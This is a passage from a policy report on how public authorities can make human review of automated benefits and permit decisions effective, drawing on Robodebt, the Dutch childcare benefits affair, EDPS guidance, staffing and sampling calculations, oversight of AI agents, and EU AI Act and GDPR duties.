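Review works well in office A, where the override rate is low because the software is usually right. The rate is also low in office B, but there it is because reviewers miss nearly all of the software's errors, so review has almost no effect.

A high override rate is no better as evidence of careful work. If a reviewer in office A overrode every tenth decision without looking at it, the rate would rise to 10%. On average, this would correct 10 errors but make 990 correct decisions wrong, leaving 1,080 people with a wrong decision, compared with 100 without any review.

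The override rate becomes useful once someone has measured the error rate independently, because reviewers can't have corrected more errors than the number of decisions they overrode. If an audit found that 10% of decisions in office B were wrong, its reviewers would have caught at most a tenth of the errors.

Error rates in benefits decisions can be high. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Ho, 2026) cites an error rate of 44% for denials of SNAP, the American food assistance programme, and estimates of 20–40% for the Department of Labor's compensation system for injured workers. If supervisors reversed 2% of denials in a programme where 44% were wrong, they would catch no more than one error in 22. Such figures are also a reason not to treat human judgement as the standard of correctness. A reviewer who is wrong more often than the software may make the results worse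 by overriding it.

To measure the detection rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch, an authority needs cases for which it knows the right answer. It has to give reviewers a mixture of correct and incorrect outputs, without telling them which are which, and count both the errors they catch and the correct outputs they change. A small test gives an imprecise estimate. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 known errors, the detection rate in the test is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71–87%.

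Errors discovered later are a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. Australia's list of 985 unlawful cancellations contains only decisions that went ahead, and an error that a caseworker corrects on the spot may never appear on such a list. Judged from the list alone, any reviewer would appear to catch no errors.

A detection rate also applies only to the kind of error tested. Reviewers who catch nearly every mistyped amount could still miss every payment that the software wrongly stopped because it averaged income over the year.

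### Which remedies help?

Letting reviewers see the rules may help a little. In the permit experiment, participants got 25.8 out of 30 decisions right with the fixed-rule software and 24.7 with machine learning, a difference of about four percentage points. They caught at least 72% of the system's errors with the fixed-rule software and at least 64% with machine learning. But explanations were not the only difference between the two settings, since the machine-learning model also gave a certainty estimate and may have made different mistakes.

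Other evidence on explanations is discouraging. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see that the generic AI gave men a better grade for being men, yet they followed it as often as the fair one. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes another experiment in which neither an explanation of the algorithm nor several rounds of practice taught people to disregard poor recommendations. An explanation is probably most useful when it contains something the reviewer can compare with the law, such as the division by 12 in the September case.

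None of these experiments tested *confidence scores* separately. The machine-learning suggestions in the permit experiment came with a score, but there was no version without one for comparison. Reviewers could have trouble using a suggestion that is "60% certain", just as the Douglas County teams did not know what to do with a middling number when they had to make a yes-or-no decision.

Gaudeul and colleagues warned people about discrimination, but people did not rely on the generic AI less than on the fair one. They might have relied on it even more without the warning, but the experiment did not test this. After the Dutch scandal, which served as a much stronger warning, civil servants did follow the algorithm less. They did not necessarily catch more of its errors, because distrust also leads people to reject correct advice.

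Experience made the largest difference. In the permit experiment, experienced participants got about three more decisions right than inexperienced ones when both had software, and four more when neither did. That gap of 10–13 percentage points is two to three times the difference between the two kinds of software. These results don't show that training would have the same effect, because experience was not assigned at random and international students may differ from the others in many ways. Some staff in Douglas County were unsure what the score meant after their three-hour course, but with no untrained group for comparison, this is little evidence of what better training could achieve.

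Deciding before seeing the output kept the Douglas County teams independent. It may also have made them too attached to their first view, since they spent more effort explaining the score away than reconsidering the case. Deciding first protects reviewers from wrong scores but also keeps them from benefiting from correct ones. Which effect is larger depends on how often the software is right and how good the staff's decisions are without it. A useful trial would show some reviewers the output before they decide and others afterwards, with known errors included in the output for both groups.

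Janssen and colleagues recommend involving more than one person. Their results support this fairly well, because wrong decisions did not dominate in any case. This suggests that a majority vote among the participants would usually have been right. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, together they miss 9%. But two caseworkers in the same office are rarely independent, because they have had the same training and see the same screen, and if both have forgotten a hardship condition, neither would find it.

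*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews earlier studies and reports that time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance on software, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

### Language models

Nearly all of this evidence concerns scores and short suggestions from systems that are several years old. A caseworker can ignore a score of 12 because it comes without reasons, whereas a language model can supply a full page of reasons. PlanAssist gives planning officers an initial assessment of the whole application.

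The clearest results so far come from chatbots that answer caseworkers' questions. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles of a chatbot for complex programmes such as SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the most difficult cases. Use of the chatbot tended to decline over time.

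That is a far larger improvement than any in the older experiments, but it measures how much the tool helps, not how well people check it. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of chatbot advice for caseworkers as showing that chatbots can help with factual questions *when they are accurate*. Caseworkers gain most from a chatbot on questions they could not have answered alone, but they are also least likely to recognise a wrong answer to those questions. An authority that measures only the average improvement could easily overlook this risk.

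According to The Parliament Magazine's article, millions of ChatGPT's early users easily spotted its factual errors. This offers little reassurance now, because obvious mistakes become rarer as models improve, and the remaining ones are more likely to look like a competent colleague's work.

### From the laboratory to the office

The detection rates in the permit experiment are probably higher than reviewers in an ordinary office would achieve. Half of the suggestions the students reviewed were wrong. If the software is wrong only once in a hundred cases, a reviewer may go days without finding an error, and it becomes natural to stop looking. The students also had the relevant law next to each case, whereas a caseworker may have to search for both the law and the facts.

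Officials do not always have more time per case than participants in laboratory studies. The students spent between 40 seconds and two and a half minutes on a case, whereas the Douglas County teams took 12 minutes and an EU border guard judges a traveller in 12 seconds. How well a laboratory result transfers therefore depends on which office it is applied to.

Hour-long experiments can't show how trust develops. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that the best evidence of automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable systems every day. The researchers expect officials to defer more as they get used to software that performs well. Kentucky's judges instead came to defer less. Releases before trial rose when the state made risk scores mandatory, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Reliance can evidently increase or decrease over time, so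 an authority that tests its reviewers only in the month the system starts will not know how they perform two years later.

Across settings, people seem to use a system's advice unevenly. Recruiters, judges and child-welfare teams all followed it in some cases and not in others, often for reasons that had little to do with whether it was correct. It is therefore risky to apply a detection rate measured elsewhere, even at another public authority with similar software.

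The extension of PlanAssist to 12 more councils would be a good opportunity to measure directly how often officers catch the tool's errors. The councils could randomly vary whether officers see the tool's recommendation before or after reading the plans. They could also include some applications that experienced planners have already decided and for which the tool's recommendation is known to be wrong.

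## How must an authority be organised for review to work?

In Australia and the Netherlands, officials warned their own authorities that benefit claimants were being treated wrongly, and the authorities carried on. The officials knew enough to see the problem but could not make anyone act on it.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, relied on almost the same mistake as the program in the invented housing-benefit case. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services instead took the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office and averaged them over the period of employment, often a whole financial year. If the average was too high for the benefit paid and the person did not explain the difference, the system raised a debt. This account comes from the Royal Commission's overview of its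 investigation, in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week.

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for the legislation. In November 2014 its in-house lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that there is no evidence that Social Services passed this advice on at the time. But in January 2015 its officials told Human Services that the plan needed a change in the law. Human Services responded by deleting the references to averaging from its proposal. Cabinet then approved a version stating that no legislation was necessary.

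Human Services also had evidence that averaging didn't work. Its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of debts calculated this way differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023).

In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then her director, that staff could not investigate cases properly. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes her as writing that staff had to "ignore evidence that no debt exists". A year later she wrote to the department's secretary, its most senior official, who failed to engage with her concerns, according to the Royal Commission. Johnson (2023) reports that other frontline staff told the Commission that they and their bosses had known the debts were illegal. These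 staff stayed anonymous because they feared repercussions.

The scheme continued despite several more chances to stop it. In January 2017 an acting secretary asked for legal advice on averaging, because the department had never obtained any on the way the scheme used it. The Royal Commission found that the secretary got staff to drop the request. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated that year, Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice and then gave a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited that report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was legal.

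Meanwhile, a tribunal cancelled some of the debts because averaging could not prove that they existed. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's income. In August 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services, in draft advice, that the practice was not permissible. The department paid the invoice but never had the advice finalised. The government did not stop raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had given the same advice and two people had gone to court. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.75 billion.

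From early 2017, a member of staff had to carry out a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. The averaging rule itself did not change, so a caseworker who followed the procedure perfectly would have produced an unlawful debt. Over the three financial years from mid-2017, the department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services while the departments were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including the secretary and the chief counsel of Human Services. Deliberate deception explains part of what happened, but not why a draft legal opinion could go unused for more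 than a year.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused many families of fraud. In March 2017, one of its technical coordinators, Palmen, wrote a memo advising it to compensate a group of parents in a case known as CAF 11 Hawaii. According to the record of a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the authority did not follow the advice, and the case grew into the childcare benefits scandal.

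The reason the warning had no effect is less clear than in Australia. The director of the benefits division thought the division had already dealt with several of the memo's points. For example, it no longer stopped payments before asking parents for evidence. That change could protect new claimants, but it did not help parents who had already lost their money.

PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo Palmen’* (2021), which traces what happened to the memo, reports that it became known by its author's name only in late 2020. Members of the Tweede Kamer who examined the investigation noted two points on which PwC could not establish how far senior officials and politicians had been involved in the response. A parliamentary inquiry, the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, concluded in *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) that all three branches of the state had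 been blind to people and to the law.

An authority should be able to trace how a warning was handled as easily as how a decision was made. For the Palmen memo, that would have meant recording who received it, who decided not to follow it, and why. A manager who has to sign a decision not to follow a warning may also think harder about it.

### Power to override and to halt

Someone must be able to halt the whole system, because a caseworker who can only correct single cases cannot fix a rule that is wrong for everyone. If a Robodebt compliance officer had been able to cancel ten unfounded debts a day, that would have been 50 a week, while the department was sending out 20,000 notices a week.

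The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns against assuming that overseers have such power. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of the algorithm that England's exams regulator used in 2020 to standardise school grades. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. The paper adds that people who do have the power may not use it, because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right.

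In May 2026 the EDPS followed this up with practical measures in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist recommends that an overseer's job description explicitly include overriding decisions. It also recommends giving overseers "stop-the-line" authority, a term from factory work, to pause the entire system if they suspect a systemic fault. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a legal test, but nearly all of it would suit a national benefits office, including one that uses fixed-rule software.

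Pausing only the decisions that go against claimants makes more sense than halting a benefits system completely, which would hurt the people it is meant to protect. Payments would then continue during the pause. If the invented office stops 600 payments of 420 euros a month, a month's pause costs at most 252,000 euros, even if every stop was correct. The office could let a reviewer's pause take effect at once and require a senior manager to give written reasons for lifting it. Otherwise the reviewer has to persuade others before any decision is paused, which took years in Australia.

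### Reprisals and targets

Reviewers have no real option to stop an automated system if doing so would end their careers. Statutory protection can help, but an authority can also do a good deal itself by letting reviewers report to someone outside their own chain of command and by not holding an override against them merely because the software was right in that case.

The EDPS wants failures to lead to root-cause analysis, a step-by-step search for the underlying problem, rather than scapegoating. For the September stop, the analysis might begin with the division by 12. Nobody may have noticed it because every test case had a steady income, perhaps because a programmer chose the test cases without a lawyer. Disciplining the caseworker who missed the stop would not correct the calculation or the way test cases are chosen.

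An authority can treat honest mistakes as information and still punish people who hide legal advice. The Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt (Wong, 2024, *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music*).

Bad news may also fail to reach senior officials even when nobody has made an open threat. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than it had assumed. Staff drafted a brief for the secretary, but it was never sent. One official told the Royal Commission about a fear of delivering "bad news".

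Targets make this worse. The idea for Robodebt came from a compliance branch under pressure to increase its volume of work, and the savings were in the budget before anyone had properly tested the method. Reviewers should therefore not have targets for closing cases, or report to the manager who has to deliver the savings or clear the backlog.

The EDPS suggests measuring oversight by the share of errors that reviewers detect and how often they override the system, and reporting both figures to management. The detection rate is more informative.

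It also proposes a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review, and breaks after demanding decisions. A maximum of 12 files in six hours of review allows an average of at least 30 minutes per file, provided that managers don't treat 12 as the minimum.

For decisions with serious consequences, the checklist calls for at least two people to review the case independently. The second reviewer should not see the first one's conclusion. The authority should record how often they disagree and have a fixed procedure for breaking ties, with senior management as the last resort. The checklist applies the same procedure when a reviewer disagrees with an output that the system rates as high-confidence. This could discourage reviewers from overriding the software, because overriding it becomes more work than agreeing with it. An authority could avoid this by also sending the second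 reviewer a random selection of cases in which the first reviewer agreed with the system.

### Escalation between caseworkers, lawyers and technicians

In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, Mulgan (2024) assigns much of the responsibility for the scheme's illegality to the heads of the in-house legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts. He also blames senior managers who did not press for independent advice. Caseworkers and junior lawyers had each found part of the problem, but their warnings went up separate reporting lines and stopped near the top.

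Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubts about averaging from early 2017. She asked for permission to get outside legal advice, but her superiors declined. A more senior official agreed in 2018, which led to the draft advice that nobody finalised. Lumley compiled a folder with a chronology and all the legal advice on the scheme, and in December 2018 she was still asking what had happened to the draft.

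The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that, within three months of receiving draft legal advice, the department either have it finalised or record why it decided not to. The same rule would be useful for consultants' reports. PwC had nearly finished a critical report on Robodebt in 2017, but Human Services never took delivery of it.

In the invented benefits office, escalation could work as follows. A caseworker notices that the claimant had no wages in September and registers a question, which gets a number and a deadline. A technician confirms within two days that the program divides annual income by 12. A lawyer then has a week to say whether the statute allows that. If it does not, the office pauses the benefit stops, a system reviewer searches for everyone else whose income changed during the year, and the caseworker gets a reply. If anyone misses a deadline,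 the question moves up automatically.

The technician is important because the legal question becomes clear only after someone has established what the program does. A lawyer who hears only that "the income looks wrong" may reply that the authority is entitled to check incomes, which is true but does not address the problem.

The route for raising questions also needs to lead to someone outside the project. If it ends with the executive who promised the savings, a faster process only brings the warning sooner to someone who does not want to hear it. Internal auditors could receive all questions still open after, say, a month. They should also see questions that the project's managers have closed, because a project team could close an inconvenient question without resolving it.

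### Rule owners and feedback from appeals

In Robodebt, one department was responsible for the law and the other for the software. The secretary of Social Services assured the Ombudsman in writing that the system met the legal requirements, without knowing of his department's 2014 legal advice or asking for any. When Australia later changed the law for a different scheme from "must cancel" to "may cancel", that scheme's software kept applying the old rule for more than two years.

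Such gaps would be easier to notice if each rule had a named owner. For the income rule, the office's register would list the provision, the agreed meaning of "in that month", the lawyer who approved it, the programmer who coded it, and the software version that contains it. The owner would have to approve the rule again whenever the statute or the relevant code changed. The office should name the owner's post as well as the person, so that the duty passes to a successor when the owner leaves.

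Reviewers' instructions can go out of date in the same way. The EDPS advises reassessing the oversight procedure at every system update, since a change in the logic can make earlier training obsolete. For example, if an update changes "income" from an annual average to a monthly figure, caseworkers need to know the same day.

Appeals are the easiest way for an authority to find faulty rules, because claimants look for the errors themselves. But the authority can easily miss the pattern when the appeals are divided among caseworkers. If 1,000 people wrongly lose a payment and 2% of them appeal, ten caseworkers receive two appeals each, and no one sees that the cases are connected. Somebody has to count successful appeals by rule and software version, and check after each one whether the program treated other people in the same way.

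That count should include cases the authority concedes. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Australian Federal Court in February 2019. Human Services recalculated the debt within days, and later tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. An office that counts only lost cases would not have recorded hers. Human Services also benefited because the tribunal's first-level decisions were unpublished, so other claimants and their lawyers could not easily use them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing the significant ones, and wanted both departments to have a system for alerting senior officials to them.

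### How much review can an authority afford?

Suppose the benefits office makes 12,000 automated decisions a month and each reviewer works 150 hours a month. Reviewing every decision for six minutes would take 1,200 hours, or eight full-time reviewers. Tracing the income to its source, checking for hardship and reading the letter could easily take 30 minutes per decision, in which case the office would need 40 reviewers.

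| What reviewers check | Minutes per review | Hours a month | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 6 | 1,200 | 8 |
| Every decision | 30 | 6,000 | 40 |
| Every stopped payment, by two people independently | 30 | 600 | 4 |
| A random sample of 300 decisions | 30 | 150 | 1 |

An office that assigns eight people to review everything has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, that six minutes per review is enough. For the same money, it could have two people each spend half an hour on every stopped payment and still have four reviewers left for sampling and complaints.

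Sampling works well for common faults. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty decision, because the chance that all 300 are free of the fault is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

If a fault affects 0.1% of decisions, or 12 people a month, a monthly sample of 300 files has a 26% chance of including at least one affected case. Reaching 95% would take about ten months, by which time 120 people would have received a wrong decision. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. Here that would mean 1,200 files a month and four reviewers, and the sample would still miss the fault in about three months out of ten.

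A better choice of files can help more than a larger sample. Suppose all 12 wrong decisions are among the 600 stopped payments. A random sample of 150 stops then has a 97% chance of including at least one wrong decision, for half the work of the general sample. The EDPS wants samples to include both positive and negative outcomes, which is a good reason to draw a separate sample for each. The office should still do some general sampling, because a sample of stops would miss payments that were wrongly made, or wrongly reduced but not stopped.

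These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every faulty decision they see. If they notice only 70% of faulty decisions, the chance of finding the 1% fault falls from 95% to 88%. This is a reason to give sampled files more time than routine ones.

Reviewers also lose concentration when they rarely find errors. Someone who reads 12 files a day from a system with a 1% error rate will come across an error about once every eight working days. The EDPS recommends regularly inserting artificial anomalies and measuring how accurately and quickly people respond. Adding one file with an artificial error each day would take up about 8% of this reviewer's time and ensure that they encounter an error daily. The office must remove these test files before the system sends anyone a letter.

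### The cost objection

Some officials think authorities no longer have the resources for constant human review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called a human in the loop "untenable" at a conference in October 2026 because the department lacked the staff and contract support after cutbacks. He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring, but only where an agency has analysed its networks and has a sound system for managing risk.

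Rojas was talking about IT and network security, where his proposal makes a lot of sense. An agent that cannot delete files will not delete them by mistake, and software can watch network traffic for unusual activity better than a person can. Ajay Phogat, a US border agency official at the same event, still favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because the adult remains responsible for what happens.

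A wrong benefits decision can look entirely normal. A program that may only read wage data and write to one field has minimal privileges, but it can still misstate someone's monthly income by dividing their annual wages by 12. Monitoring will not raise an alarm if the program does this every night as designed. Limited privileges would help if the office based the limits on a decision's legal effect, for example by letting the software grant or continue a payment but letting only a person stop one.

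A handful of reviewers can provide much of the benefit of review if they concentrate on adverse decisions and well-chosen samples. Employing forty reviewers to read every decision may well cost more than the software saves, and eight who have to hurry through them all may achieve little.

High review costs may also be a sign that the system is faulty. The EDPS considers a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly unsuitable for use until it is fixed. If an authority needs 40 reviewers because its software is so often wrong, it should spend the money on fixing the software instead.

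Robodebt is an example of what saving on staff can cost. Before the scheme, staff manually reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year. The scheme began with 866,857, which would have taken 43 years at that pace, so the predicted savings depended on removing staff from the process. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the government budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion but achieved about A$406 million, while the scheme and its unwinding cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. More caseworkers might not have prevented this, because the rule itself was at fault, but the government would have prevented it by acting on the legal advice from 2014 that it had already paid for.

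### Organising the oversight of AI agents

A rule owner can approve each new version of a fixed-rule program, because there may be only a few versions a year. AI agents, however, choose their own steps in each case. If three agents each take five steps per case, 12,000 cases a month produce 180,000 steps, and no lawyer or data protection officer can approve them one by one.

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, asked whether public bodies are organised to oversee AI agents. They interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and a municipal one. In these organisations, separate units handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at particular points, such as when a project started or when it began using a new kind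 of data. Oversight generally ended once a unit had approved the project.

The relationship between project teams and compliance units was often adversarial. Some teams reduced the scope of their projects before the compliance units had seen them. Outside the digital units, staff tended to have few digital skills and a heavy workload, so they saw overseeing an imperfect tool as one more burden. Only one interviewee knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

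Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents will make these problems worse, because they act constantly and work across departments. In the benefits office, the agents would use wage data from one department, letters from another and legal rules from a third. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that daily oversight has to move to the departments that use the agents. Some central oversight should remain, partly because caseworkers who spend all day with an agent may come to judge cases as it does.

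They also advise developers to build separate tools for technical specialists and caseworkers, and to involve caseworkers in designing theirs. A caseworker can do little with a list of database queries but could use a screen that shows which letter the agent took a fact from. Oversight must also allow for old systems and paper files, where an agent's log will be incomplete.

The interviewees had better experiences when organisations brought together specialists from different units. In one arrangement, these specialists sat on a project's steering team from the start. In another, AI specialists from across the organisation formed an informal network. Both arrangements reportedly made projects more successful and oversight smoother.

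Six people are a very small sample, and all had taken a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most officials. They described how their organisations oversee existing digital projects, and the researchers' conclusions about agents are a plausible inference from this.

The benefits office could still require the rule owner's approval whenever someone changes an agent's model, its instructions or the databases it can use, and rerun a fixed set of test cases each time. Between changes, the office would rely on the same sampling it uses for other software, but the reviewer would need more time per file to trace a fact from one agent to the next.

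### Pooling reviewers between small municipalities

Sampling is harder for small authorities. A municipality that decides 400 cases a month would have to review about 210 of them, more than half, to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1%. Only four decisions would be faulty, and a smaller sample could too easily miss all four.

Ten such municipalities with the same software could share the work. Together they decide 4,000 cases a month, and a random sample of about 290, or 29 from each municipality, gives the same 95% chance. At 30 minutes per file, this takes 145 hours, roughly one full-time post between them, whereas ten separate samples would take seven. They could also jointly employ a lawyer and a technician, who would not have enough work in any one municipality.

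The calculation works only if all ten municipalities share the fault. Those that run different versions of the software, or have their own rules on hardship, need separate samples for the parts that differ. The municipalities could reduce the problem by buying the software together and installing updates at the same time.

It would be sensible for the ten municipalities to pool their system reviewers and leave individual cases to local staff, who know the claimants' circumstances and can call them. Each municipality would remain responsible for its own decisions. The municipalities would have to agree in advance on a legal basis for sharing personal data and on who may pause the software. If the pool can only send a report to ten managers, each may wait for the others to act. A better agreement would let the pool suspend automatic payment stops in all ten municipalities at once and require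 written reasons from any municipality that resumes them.

A pool could also spread mistakes. If its only lawyer misreads "in that month", ten municipalities adopt the error, and comparing their results will not reveal it because they all agree. Two pools could exchange a few files every month so that someone with a different reading of the statute occasionally sees them.

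## What does the law already require beyond documentation?

An authority can choose to give its reviewers enough time, the power to pause a system and a safe way to report errors. Some laws require parts of this, mostly in general terms. In the EU, the duties come from the AI Act, which regulates AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that any kind of software makes about people from their personal data.

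### What the AI Act expects of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the provider of a high-risk system, who has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
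- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Both articles apply to benefits and visa systems from 2 December 2027.

Neither article is much use without the other. A supplier can put an override button on the caseworker's screen, but only the benefits office can allow caseworkers to use it and give them enough time to decide when they should.

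The Act deals fairly well with two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, power and knowledge. The duty to support overseers may help them stay alert. But neither article stops managers from setting quotas of closed cases, which weaken overseers' intention to do the job properly.

The Act does not define "necessary" competence. It sets no training hours, test or minimum time per case, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. It also does not mention knowledge of the law that governs the decision. A regulator could reasonably read Article 26(2) as requiring that knowledge, since an overseer who does not know the hardship rule cannot tell when an output ignores it. An authority could just as easily conclude that a course on the software is enough.

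The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that it is disproportionate, so the exception covers many of the bodies most likely to use such systems.

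Some software for a listed use is not classed as high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessor. A provider might argue that this exception covers an agent that summarises claimants' letters. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, and the provider would have to show that the summary does not materially influence the outcome. That would be difficult if the agent could leave a threatened eviction out of the summary.

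National market surveillance authorities will enforce these duties. They can fine a deployer up to €15 million for breaching Article 26, but each member state decides how far such fines apply to its own public bodies. In a country that exempts public bodies, a benefits office could still receive an order to correct its practice, but not a fine.

### The weaker duty on AI literacy

The AI literacy duty covers far more people because it applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. It has applied since February 2025, but the EU weakened it in July 2026.

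The old Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, they now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Both versions require them to consider what staff already know, how staff will use the system, and whom it will affect.

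Suppose the benefits office trains 30 caseworkers, and five still think afterwards that a flag proves fraud. Under the old wording, the office would probably have had to train those five again, because it had to aim for a sufficient level. Under the new wording, it can argue more easily that the course was enough.

The practical difference may be smaller than the wording suggests. *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025), a Dutch publication on AI literacy, cites the European Commission's explanation that the old article did not require employers to measure each person's AI literacy or obtain certificates either. Under that article, a demonstrable lack of AI literacy could count against an organisation when a regulator assessed an incident. Under the new wording, a regulator might still take this into account, but would have to show that the organisation had done too little to support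 its staff.

The European Union explains in the amending regulation that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller enterprises in particular. That is a weak reason for lowering the standard for a ministry or a national benefits agency, which the new article also covers. The Commission now has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives has to recommend common objectives. The examples and objectives could make the duty more concrete, but they do not bind employers.

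From December 2027, Article 26(2) will still require the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence, regardless of Article 4. Until then, the literacy duty in Article 4 is the only one of the two in force. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm, so a caseworker could be AI literate without knowing anything about housing benefit.

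Another change from July 2026 should help system reviewers. A reviewer usually needs to know people's ethnicity to check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, but the GDPR gives special protection to this and other sensitive data. Article 4a now allows deployers, as well as providers, to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

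The authority must first establish that other data, such as artificial or anonymised records, would not be good enough. It must also restrict access, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. This article does not require deployers to look for bias, so an authority that does not want to find any can leave the permission unused.

### Software that only follows rules

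These duties may not apply to the program that stopped the September payment, because the Act covers only systems that infer how to generate their output. According to the preamble, systems that automatically carry out operations under rules defined solely by people should not count as AI. The legislators wanted to separate AI from ordinary software, which public offices have used for decades.

A programmer chose every step of the benefits program, so the program does not seem to infer anything. The Act would therefore probably not require the office to ensure its caseworkers' AI literacy, provide a stop button or appoint a competent overseer.

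Robodebt and the Australian cancellation system would probably have been outside the Act for the same reason if they had operated in the EU. The distinction makes some sense for a law about AI, because explaining a division by 12 takes no special techniques, but losing a payment does a person just as much harm when the software is simple.

The boundary between AI and other software is also uncertain, because expert systems count as AI. Software that works out a claimant's entitlement from a large set of linked legal rules might qualify, even though people wrote all the rules. Two municipalities could buy similar software, classify it differently, and train their staff to different standards.

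If an authority replaced the program's last step with a statistical model, the Act would be much more likely to apply. If it did, the authority would have to appoint a competent overseer, even though the system would make the same kinds of decisions as before and might make them better.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Data-protection law does not have this gap, because it refers to automated processing of any kind. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's housing benefit has legal effects.

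Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: a contract that makes the decision necessary, a law that permits it, and the person's explicit consent. A benefits office will normally need a law, because it has no contract with the claimant and consent means little when someone needs the money.

The right to human review depends on which exception allows the automated decision. If the exception is contract or consent, Article 22 itself gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to comment and to contest the decision. If a law permits the automation, that law must provide suitable safeguards. According to the GDPR's preamble, these should include human intervention, but the claimant has to check the national law for the form it takes.

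An authority without such a law has to involve a person in each decision. The EU's data protection authorities have agreed that this person must have the competence and authority to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Token involvement does not count, nor does adding a reviewer only to avoid Article 22.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice decided that a score can be an automated decision even if somebody else acts on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scores worked but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

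The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The ruling prevents a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score under these rules. The bank could not have explained it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

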